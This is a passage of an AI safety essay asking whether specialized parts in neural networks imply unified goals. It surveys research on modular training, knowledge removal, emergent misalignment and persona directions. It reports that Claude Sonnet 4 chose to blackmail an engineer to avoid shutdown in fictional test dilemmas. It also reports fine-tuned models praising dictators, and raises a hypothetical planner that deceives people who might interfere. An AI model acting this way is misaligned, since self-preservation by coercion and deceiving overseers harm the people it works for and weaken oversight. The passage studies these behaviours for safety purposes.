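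The first four tests mostly concern capabilities, or what a system can do. The last concerns dispositions, or how it tends to use those capabilities, such as whether it warns people about risks or hides them. A developer might isolate a model's knowledge of chemistry without isolating its honesty, so capabilities and dispositions need separate evidence.

### Layers that compensate for one another

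Disabling a part may change little even if the part normally does a lot, because other parts can compensate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, disabled one attention layer in a language model and found that another layer compensated. They also found that some late feed-forward layers normally lower the score of the model's most likely next word.

The invented numbers below show how both effects could hide a layer's importance. Each row is a contribution to the model's score for "Paris" when a user asks for the capital of France.

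| | Intact model | Attention layer A disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Attention layer A | +4.0 | 0 |
| Attention layer B | +0.5 | +2.0 |
| Late feed-forward layer | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| All other layers | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Total | 5.0 | 3.5 |

Layer A contributed 4 points to the score, but removing it lowers the score by only 1.5 because layer B then adds more and the late layer subtracts less.

This compensation requires no learning, unlike much of the recovery that follows brain damage. McGrath and colleagues were surprised to find it in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training and so could train the network to work without them. Later studies of the effect include *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) and *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026).

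McGrath and colleagues also found that disabling one layer usually affected only a few later ones. This should make it easier to remove a part without wider damage, but the capability that the removal was meant to delete may partly survive.

### Choosing where a network learns something

Developers can also try to decide in advance where in a network a capability will develop. *Gradient Routing* (2024), by Alex Cloud and colleagues, presents a method that controls which parts of the network each piece of training data can change. Training normally computes a gradient for every weight, which indicates how to change that weight to reduce the error. The method blocks some of these gradients, depending on the data. Suppose a sentence about viruses would normally raise weight A by 0.02 and weight B by 0.03. If only B belongs to the part reserved for biology, the method raises B but not A.

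Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a variant called selective gradient masking. The original method blocks gradients as they flow back through the neurons' activity, which also disturbs learning elsewhere. The variant computes all the gradients normally and then discards those for the weights it needs to protect. It also trains the rest of the network to work without the reserved part:

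| Training text | Active during prediction | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as biology | Whole network | Biology part only |
| Labeled as general | Everything except the biology part | Everything except the biology part |
| Unlabeled | Whole network | Whole network |

After training, the developer sets the biology part to zero.

Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia this way. The biology part consisted of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons in each layer. They compared removing this part with data filtering, which leaves biology articles out of the training data. At the same level of general knowledge, removing the part left less knowledge of biology in the model than filtering did.

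A model could learn less biology when it trains on biology articles than when they are filtered out, probably because articles on other subjects, such as medicine, also contain biology. With filtering, the whole network learns from this remaining material, whereas selective masking tends to draw it into the part that already handles biology. Shilov and colleagues measured this effect in smaller models trained on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove. In one test, the rest of the network learned only about as much from 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000, less than 1% of that number.

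The method made training on general knowledge about 5% less efficient, but the removal was hard to reverse. When Shilov and colleagues trained the finished Wikipedia model further on text that was half biology, it needed 92 million tokens of biology to catch up with an ordinary model. A model treated with RMU, which tries to erase knowledge after training by disrupting a model's internal activity on the unwanted subject, needed only 13 million. These numbers are weak evidence about dangerous abilities in large models, because the experiments used small models and measured how well they predicted text. A user could also paste the missing biology into a prompt.

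### Modules that developers can switch off

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several capabilities at once. Its method, GRAM, adds a module for each sensitive subject, consisting of a small group of neurons in every feed-forward layer. When the model trains on virology, it predicts with both its general weights and its virology module, but training updates the module more often. When it trains on general text, it sometimes uses a randomly chosen module, so that it will work well whichever modules are present later.

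One test used a model with 800 million weights and separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. Deleting a module removed the capability nearly as well as filtering the relevant data out of training. Filtering needed five training runs to produce five versions of the model. GRAM produced all five from one run, which can yield 2⁴ = 16 versions because each of the four modules can be on or off.

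Roland and colleagues also compared GRAM with LoRA, a common way to add small sets of weights to a finished model. Both methods isolated capabilities well, but GRAM's modules were easier to combine. When the researchers switched on all the LoRA additions together, performance got worse in every subject, while GRAM's virology performance stayed the same.

The researchers tested GRAM on models with up to 5 billion weights. Deleting the virology module left larger models further behind a model trained on everything, but they were still better at virology than smaller models without the module. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models. It also warns that some dangerous capabilities may be impossible to separate cleanly from general knowledge by any method.

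Even a clean separation might not be the one a developer wants. GRAM sorts knowledge by the labels on the training data, so if a label is "virology", deleting that module removes help with vaccines as well as weapons.

These methods require developers to train a model in a special way from the start. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, instead start with a finished mixture of experts and move hazardous knowledge into new experts. Their method, REX, works roughly as follows:

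1. For each existing expert, the developers compare how often the router chooses it for hazardous text and for general text. An expert that handles 30% of hazardous tokens and 28% of general ones is probably a generalist. One that handles 12% and 1% is a better candidate.
2. They copy the best candidates to create the new experts, and weaken the originals.
3. They train the model further. Hazardous text can change only the new experts, while general text can use and change only the old ones. The router learns to send hazardous text to the new experts.
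4. They delete the new experts and apply a light version of RMU to the rest of the model.

The last step is necessary because some hazardous knowledge stays behind, including in parts of the network that the extra training never changes. In a 35-billion-weight version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, deleting the new experts lowered accuracy on a test of hazardous biology by 48.4 percentage points but changed a general exam score by less than 3.

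Further ordinary training raised the REX model's hazardous biology score from 32.4% to 42.8%. The same training raised the score of a model treated only with RMU from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original model's 83.2%. But in REX, developers do this training with the new experts attached, so the experts can absorb hazardous knowledge before the developers delete them again. The result is therefore better evidence about a developer's own later training than about an outsider retraining the public version.

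### Experts from separate owners

*FlexOlmo* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, makes the parts of a mixture of experts more like services by letting different organizations train them independently, each on data that never leaves its own computers. A hospital, for example, could contribute an expert trained on its medical records. The developers could include that expert only for the hospital's staff, or remove it when their right to use the data expires.

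Under this arrangement, however, the owners cannot train their experts together on the combined data, which is how the experts in an ordinary model adjust to one another. Separately trained experts still have to use the same internal representations, so they need a common base.

FlexOlmo and GRAM make removal much easier, but they help less with the other tests. A GRAM module exchanges numbers with the general weights throughout the network, so it has no interface that an outsider could use, and a module from an unrelated model would not fit. FlexOlmo lets owners control what each expert learns from, but not what it receives when someone uses the model, because the experts in use can still draw on the whole conversation.

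### When a narrow lesson changes the whole model

Dispositions are harder to isolate. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts the best-known evidence, a 2025 study in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code, a phenomenon called emergent misalignment. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, and 6% of the time on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance.

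The effect largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course, so learning to write flawed code cannot be the whole explanation. Perhaps the model treats its training text as evidence about what kind of character is writing.

A simplified calculation shows how quickly such evidence could add up. Suppose a model starts with a 99% probability that its character is helpful and a 1% probability that it is malicious. A helpful character would slip a flaw into someone's code 1% of the time, and a malicious one 50% of the time. After one flawed example, the probability of a malicious character is

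(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.34.

After a second example, the probability is about 96%. If a teacher had asked for flawed code, both characters would be equally likely to write it, so the probability would stay at 1%. A model does not literally do this calculation, but training could have a similar effect.

Research on models' internal activity supports this explanation. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared a model's activity before and after fine-tuning. They found several patterns associated with misaligned characters, including a "toxic persona" pattern that had the strongest effect on the misbehavior. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behavior.

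Nadaf looked for a shared structure in a model with 14 billion weights before it had any bad training. The model read the same answers twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as carefully cautious. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activity should mostly reflect the change in the speaker's described character. Nadaf did this in four subjects, including code and sports, and found that the directions of these differences overlapped 657 times as much as random directions would.

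These directions also affected behavior. A model fine-tuned on bad data gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. When Nadaf removed the shared directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning, the rate fell to zero, while removing random directions hardly changed it. Adding the shared directions to the original model, which had not been fine-tuned on the bad data, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

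Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior in the training data, so this did not separate a bad disposition from a skill. In a related experiment, Nadaf blocked weight changes along the same directions, but the rate of misaligned answers stayed almost the same, at 26.6% compared with 26.7%. Controlling where a model stores a disposition may therefore be harder than controlling where it stores facts about biology, although this experiment did not use gradient routing.

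The evidence for one shared disposition has gaps. Nadaf measured only one model, and fine-tuning it on the educational version of the insecure code produced at least as many misaligned answers as fine-tuning it on the insecure code itself. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the misbehavior as broad but uneven across questions. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) summarizes a rival explanation. Networks pack many features into overlapping patterns of activity, so strengthening one feature may also strengthen others that interfere with it. That could spread bad behavior without any inference about a character.

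### Why good behavior does not always spread

Good behavior often does not spread as easily as bad behavior. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports examples of both outcomes. The researchers tested older Claude models in fictional dilemmas, such as one in which the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI always behaved well only reduced this to 15%.

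The reasons given in the examples made a large difference. When Kutasov and colleagues used examples in which the AI behaved well and also discussed its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more of these examples it fell to about 1%. They then tried training data much less like the test, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. This matched the best earlier result with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on a broader assessment of its behavior.

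Documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, also had wide effects. In one set of experiments, combining them with stories about AIs behaving well lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvements from the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

All these findings can be true if a disposition belongs to a character the model can adopt rather than to a subject. The same character might write code, give medical advice and talk about politics, so bad training in one subject can affect the others. But the model can adopt more than one character. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the dilemma had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the model sometimes treats a dilemma as the start of a dramatic story and falls back on what it learned about fictional AIs before its safety training. In those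 cases, training that improves Claude's behavior in ordinary chats may have little effect, while stories about good AIs can change what the model predicts any AI character will do.

Examples also differ in how much they reveal about a character. Many kinds of people would refuse to blackmail someone, including people who only fear being caught, but fewer would also explain why blackmail is wrong. Few well-meaning people would secretly put security flaws in someone's code, so examples of this reveal a lot despite their narrow subject.

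A model's earlier training can affect what it learns from an example. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values before the usual alignment training. Two models could then receive identical alignment training and end up with different values, depending on which documents came first.

Part of the contrast also comes from the standard researchers apply, which can make the same amount of spread look wide in one case and narrow in another. In the experiment by Betley and colleagues, misaligned answers in 6% of samples counted as a striking spread of bad behavior. If alignment training left a model misbehaving 6% of the time, developers would probably say the training had failed to generalize.

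This account is still partly conjecture, and Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why some of their methods work. But it suggests that the fifth test will be especially hard for internal parts to pass. If a developer deletes a virology module, the rest of the model will probably answer other questions in the same character as before. But if the developer trains the model to code better using careless examples, its medical advice might get worse too. Replacing a separately built coding service would not directly alter the weights of a medical one. It would be worth testing whether a method like GRAM could confine the effects of the careless examples to a coding module. Until someone shows that it can, developers who retrain one part should check the whole model's behavior, including on subjects they did not mean to change.

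## The argument from brains to AI, premise by premise

The analogy between brains and AI can now be stated as an argument:

1. Human brains have specialized parts.
2. People are nonetheless unified agents.
3. So specialized parts are compatible with unified agency.
4. Trained neural networks resemble brains in the relevant respects.
5. So specialization in a network is not, by itself, evidence that the network lacks unified goals.

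The conclusion is only that using different neurons for arithmetic and grammar does not show that a model cannot be pursuing one set of goals. This could be true even if no existing network had goals of any kind. Few researchers would deny the premise that brains have specialized parts, although they disagree about how encapsulated, innate and separable the parts are. The other steps are more open to doubt.

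### Are people coherent enough?

Someone might deny that people are unified agents, either because they agree with Kurzban that the mind has no unified self or because of the split-brain cases. Whether people are unified agents depends on how much coherence a unified agent must have.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set a strict standard in the 1940s. They proved that if an agent's preferences meet a few conditions, such as never going in circles, the agent acts as if it gave every outcome a number, called a utility, and chose the action with the highest expected utility. The expected utility of an action is

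Σ *pᵢuᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the probability of outcome *i* and *uᵢ* is its utility. People often break these conditions, so by this standard they are not fully coherent.

But the standard is a poor guide to the kind of unity that matters here. Drexler points out that very simple systems meet it easily. An agent that never acts cannot make inconsistent choices, and neither can one that acts only once, such as a program that answers a single question and shuts down. A general who wins a war despite a few inconsistent decisions would fail to meet it.

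To be unified, an agent needs only fairly consistent goals, and people who train for years to become doctors meet that standard. The analogy therefore supports the possibility that a network with specialized parts is about as unified as a person, who still has conflicting wishes. It gives much less support to the possibility that such a network pursues one simple goal above everything else, because very few people do.

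### What one example can show

One example proves that two things are compatible, so inferring compatibility from brains is sound. Brains are hardly necessary as the example, because the Modular Agentic Planner and the older cognitive architectures show the same compatibility in machines.

The conclusion needs more than compatibility, though. Suppose half of all AI systems are unified agents, and that 60% of the agents and 90% of the other systems have specialized parts. Specialization is then clearly compatible with agency. But if a researcher finds specialized parts in a system, the probability that it is an agent falls from 50% to

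(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 40%.

If 90% of both groups had specialized parts, the probability would stay at 50%. The argument therefore works only if specialization is about as common in unified agents as in other systems.

Nobody has counted the cases, but the best evidence for this premise comes from artificial neural networks that specialized on their own. The most plausible explanation for their specialization is interference between tasks, which applies whether or not a system has goals of its own. The conclusion therefore has more support than the analogy with brains alone would give it.

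Some writers use the human example as evidence of what is likely, not just what is possible. Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, notes that the only general intelligence we know of is a species of individuals who pursue open-ended goals. He takes this as a reason to expect general AI to be similar, especially if developers find it through something like evolution's semi-random search rather than by understanding how intelligence works. Having billions of human examples adds little to this evidence, because all people inherited the same basic kind of brain.

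Drexler thinks this is the wrong comparison. In *The Resource Frame* (2026), he says that people who expect a powerful AI to act as a single, unified agent are using a "creature frame" taken from biology. The blogger Scott Alexander illustrated Drexler's view in a 2019 review of an earlier Drexler report. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one body, but engineers built the car, the crane and the gun as separate machines. They might likewise build separate AI systems for writing books, inventing technology and planning strategy.

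Since then, developers have built general models that do many of these jobs, so Ngo's comparison has held up better on generality. But a general model is not necessarily an agent. Drexler argued in 2019 that even if an AI system needed human-like experience to acquire human-like skills, it would not automatically acquire human-like life goals.

### Do trained networks resemble brains?

In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015), the entrepreneur Jacob Cannell argued that nearly all of the mind's abilities are learned. In his account, the cortex consists of general-purpose modules that specialize according to the data they receive, and the basal ganglia learn to route information among them. He expected general AI to have minds fairly like ours by default, because AI developers use similar learning methods on similar data.

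His evidence included the rewired ferrets and blind people who navigate by listening to echoes. A 2011 study found that these people process the echoes mainly in what is normally visual cortex.

A reader objected that specialized regions appear in much the same places in different people, and that damage to them can cause lasting, specific deficits. Cannell replied that damage to hardware also destroys any software learned on it, so such deficits do not show that the software was innate. He was right, and Karmiloff-Smith's work on genetic disorders supports the same caution. The consistent locations are harder to explain by learning alone, although they could come from inherited long-range connections.

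The same reader pointed out that artificial networks need far more data than people do. Salatiello estimates that someone reading quickly would need 5,000 to 50,000 years to read the text used to train a current language model. This large difference in how brains and networks learn has little bearing on whether their specialized parts can serve one set of goals.

A more important question is where the goals come from. In *Two subsystems* (revised in 2026), Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem includes the cortex and makes up over 90% of the brain's volume. Its outputs are useless at first and improve with experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly innate. It sends the reward signals that determine what the rest of the brain learns to do.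 For example, it might reward a squirrel for burying nuts and a person for gaining status.

Byrnes and Cannell agree that most of the brain learns and that its reward circuitry is innate, but they draw different lessons for AI. Cannell thinks the training data matters most. Byrnes thinks all motivation ultimately comes from the steering subsystem, so AI systems could learn about the same world as people do but still want very different things. His example is high-functioning sociopaths, who can answer questions about ethics correctly but are not motivated by the answers.

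If Byrnes is right, two networks could have much the same specialized parts for language, arithmetic and predicting people, and still pursue different goals. That supports the conclusion that we can infer little about a network's goals from its specialization, but it weakens the further inference that a network with brain-like parts has human-like goals. It is also uncertain how much of the cortex learns from scratch, because the studies of two-month-olds don't settle whether some categories are present from birth.

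### Which differences matter?

A brain controls one body, so its parts have to produce compatible actions. Developers can run thousands of copies of a model at once, and the copies' actions need not be compatible. This difference weakens the case for expecting unity across copies. It matters less within a single copy that controls one robot or one bank account, because that copy has to choose between actions as an animal does.

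Natural selection also gave people drives that AI systems need not have. *The Selfish Machine* attributes to Zador and LeCun the optimistic argument that AI has no reason to develop a hunger for dominance because it did not evolve. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry similarly contrasts evolved creatures, whose drives include self-preservation and persist in every context, with machines, which have the narrow goals people program into them.

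Byrnes accepts that AI systems could lack human drives, but finds this more worrying than reassuring. Engineers can reward a system for things no animal has ever wanted, such as a larger balance in a company's bank account. This might work well until the system becomes capable enough to borrow money or hack the bank's website.

Byrnes makes a related reply to the neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins, who argues that an artificial cortex would have no goals of its own, much like a map on a table. Byrnes answers that a useful AI would also need a steering subsystem, so people have to ask whether the combination is safe. An AI's lack of evolved drives is therefore a reason to doubt that it would have human goals, but not that it would have unified ones. Language models may also imitate human drives, because they learn from text written by people.

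People keep learning as they act, so one lifetime of experience can shape all their choices. Drexler notes that AI developers can separate learning from acting. In standard reinforcement learning, the training algorithm changes the network but takes no actions, and the finished network acts without learning. In his 2019 summary of Drexler's report, Rohin Shah objects that the worrying systems are those that learn or plan while in use, for example by using an external memory. This difference between people and AI therefore depends on how developers deploy a network, and they can remove it by giving the network a lasting record of what it has done.

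Finally, engineers can read, copy, edit and retrain a network. This makes its organization much easier to investigate, though it doesn't make the network less unified. Researchers can put identical copies of a model in 10,000 situations and compare the copies' choices, whereas a person would remember the earlier tests.

In Byrnes's account of how mice escape from birds, a mouse's genes cannot connect an escape reflex to the neurons in its visual cortex that recognize birds, because nothing determines in advance which neurons those will be. Mice therefore appear to have a separate, innate detector in the brainstem. Engineers also can't know before training which parts of a network will recognize something, but afterward they can read the network to find the relevant activity and attach a monitor to it.

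### The hopeful argument

The differences between brains and networks also support a more hopeful argument:

1. Brain damage can remove one ability and spare others, so specialized parts can fail alone.
2. Engineers can impose boundaries that evolution never did.
3. So engineers can build AI systems whose parts they can limit, remove and check one at a time.
4. So they can make a whole AI system safe by making each part safe.

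The first three steps are fairly strong. G.S. is an example of the first, and GRAM's removable modules show that engineers can impose such boundaries. Shah's summary describes another advantage of clear boundaries. People who know everything a service receives can work out what information it could have, even if they cannot understand its internal workings. For example, a booking service that receives only dates and city names cannot treat customers differently because of their medical histories.

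There are also reasons besides safety to build AI this way. Salatiello argues that modularity is a design principle common to brains and AI, mainly because it helps systems learn efficiently and handle new combinations of familiar tasks. But he reports that modular networks show these advantages most clearly when designers know how a task divides into subtasks. When they don't, the modules often fail to specialize, and performance doesn't consistently improve.

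The last step needs a further premise, that the safety of the parts carries over to the whole. Selective deficits do not support this premise, because they are losses of particular abilities. Nothing in G.S.'s case suggests that losing grammar changed his goals. If AI systems are similar, removing a dangerous ability could leave a dangerous goal in place.

Goals can also come from the way a system combines its parts. In a simplified version of Salatiello's formal definition, a modular system computes

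*f*(*x*) = *g*(*m*₁(*x*), *m*₂(*x*), …),

where each *m* is a module and *g* combines their outputs. Suppose one module accurately predicts a plan's profit and another accurately predicts its harm to customers. An honest discount scores 4 for profit and 0 for harm, while a misleading advertisement scores 9 and 8. If *g* subtracts harm from profit, the system chooses the discount, by 4 to 1. If *g* looks only at profit, it chooses the advertisement. Both modules would pass the same tests in either system.

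A bounded service can cause a similar problem on its own. In the discussion below Shah's summary, Wei Dai asks what would stop a planning service from proposing a plan to cure cancer that involved deceiving anyone who might interfere. Shah replies that the dangerous subgoal would belong to the plan rather than to the service. He thinks this would be easier to deal with, but admits he cannot really say why. One possible reason is that people can read a plan before anyone carries it out, although this helps only if they read it and recognize the deception.

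Drexler gives a better reason to think that safe parts could make a safer whole. Services can compete, some can propose actions while others criticize them, and a client who distrusts one service can consult a competing one. If the services are fixed functions, they cannot negotiate with one another or adapt to one another's purposes.

This defense works best for services that developers train separately. In an ordinary neural network, a part that evaluates plans develops together with the part that proposes them, and may have the same blind spots.

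Ngo makes a similar point about Drexler's proposal, which requires each service to perform a specific task that people know about. If doing some useful computation were enough, each lobe of the brain would count as a service, and the combination could still be unsafe in all the usual ways. The hopeful argument therefore applies much better to parts with assigned jobs than to parts that researchers discover by ablation.

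### Would developers accept the boundaries?

Even if a system with clear boundaries were safe, developers might not build it. Ngo thinks powerful services are hard to make safe individually, but weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. He expects AI to have modules, but thinks that requiring their communication to be understandable to people would make it much less competitive, because networks learn better internal representations than people can design.

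Writing his own essay is an example of a task that is hard to divide, because he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, update it as he wrote and draw on a wide range of background knowledge. He also notes that people use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks, so it may be more efficient to build one system that has them all.

Shah agrees that services will probably come first, but expects a single agent to do better at most tasks once developers can build one. He expects this because training a whole system together has tended to beat designs that people divide into parts. Alexander adds that thinking may be difficult to separate from agency at all. Someone researching a question has to decide which books to read and whose advice to seek, and an AI that can make such choices may outperform one that cannot.

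How much efficiency a modular design loses probably depends on how many boundaries developers need. Selective gradient masking made training only slightly less efficient, so isolating a few dangerous subjects may take little extra compute. Requiring every exchange between parts to be understandable to people would be a much larger restriction, and nobody has measured how much efficiency a frontier model would lose under it.
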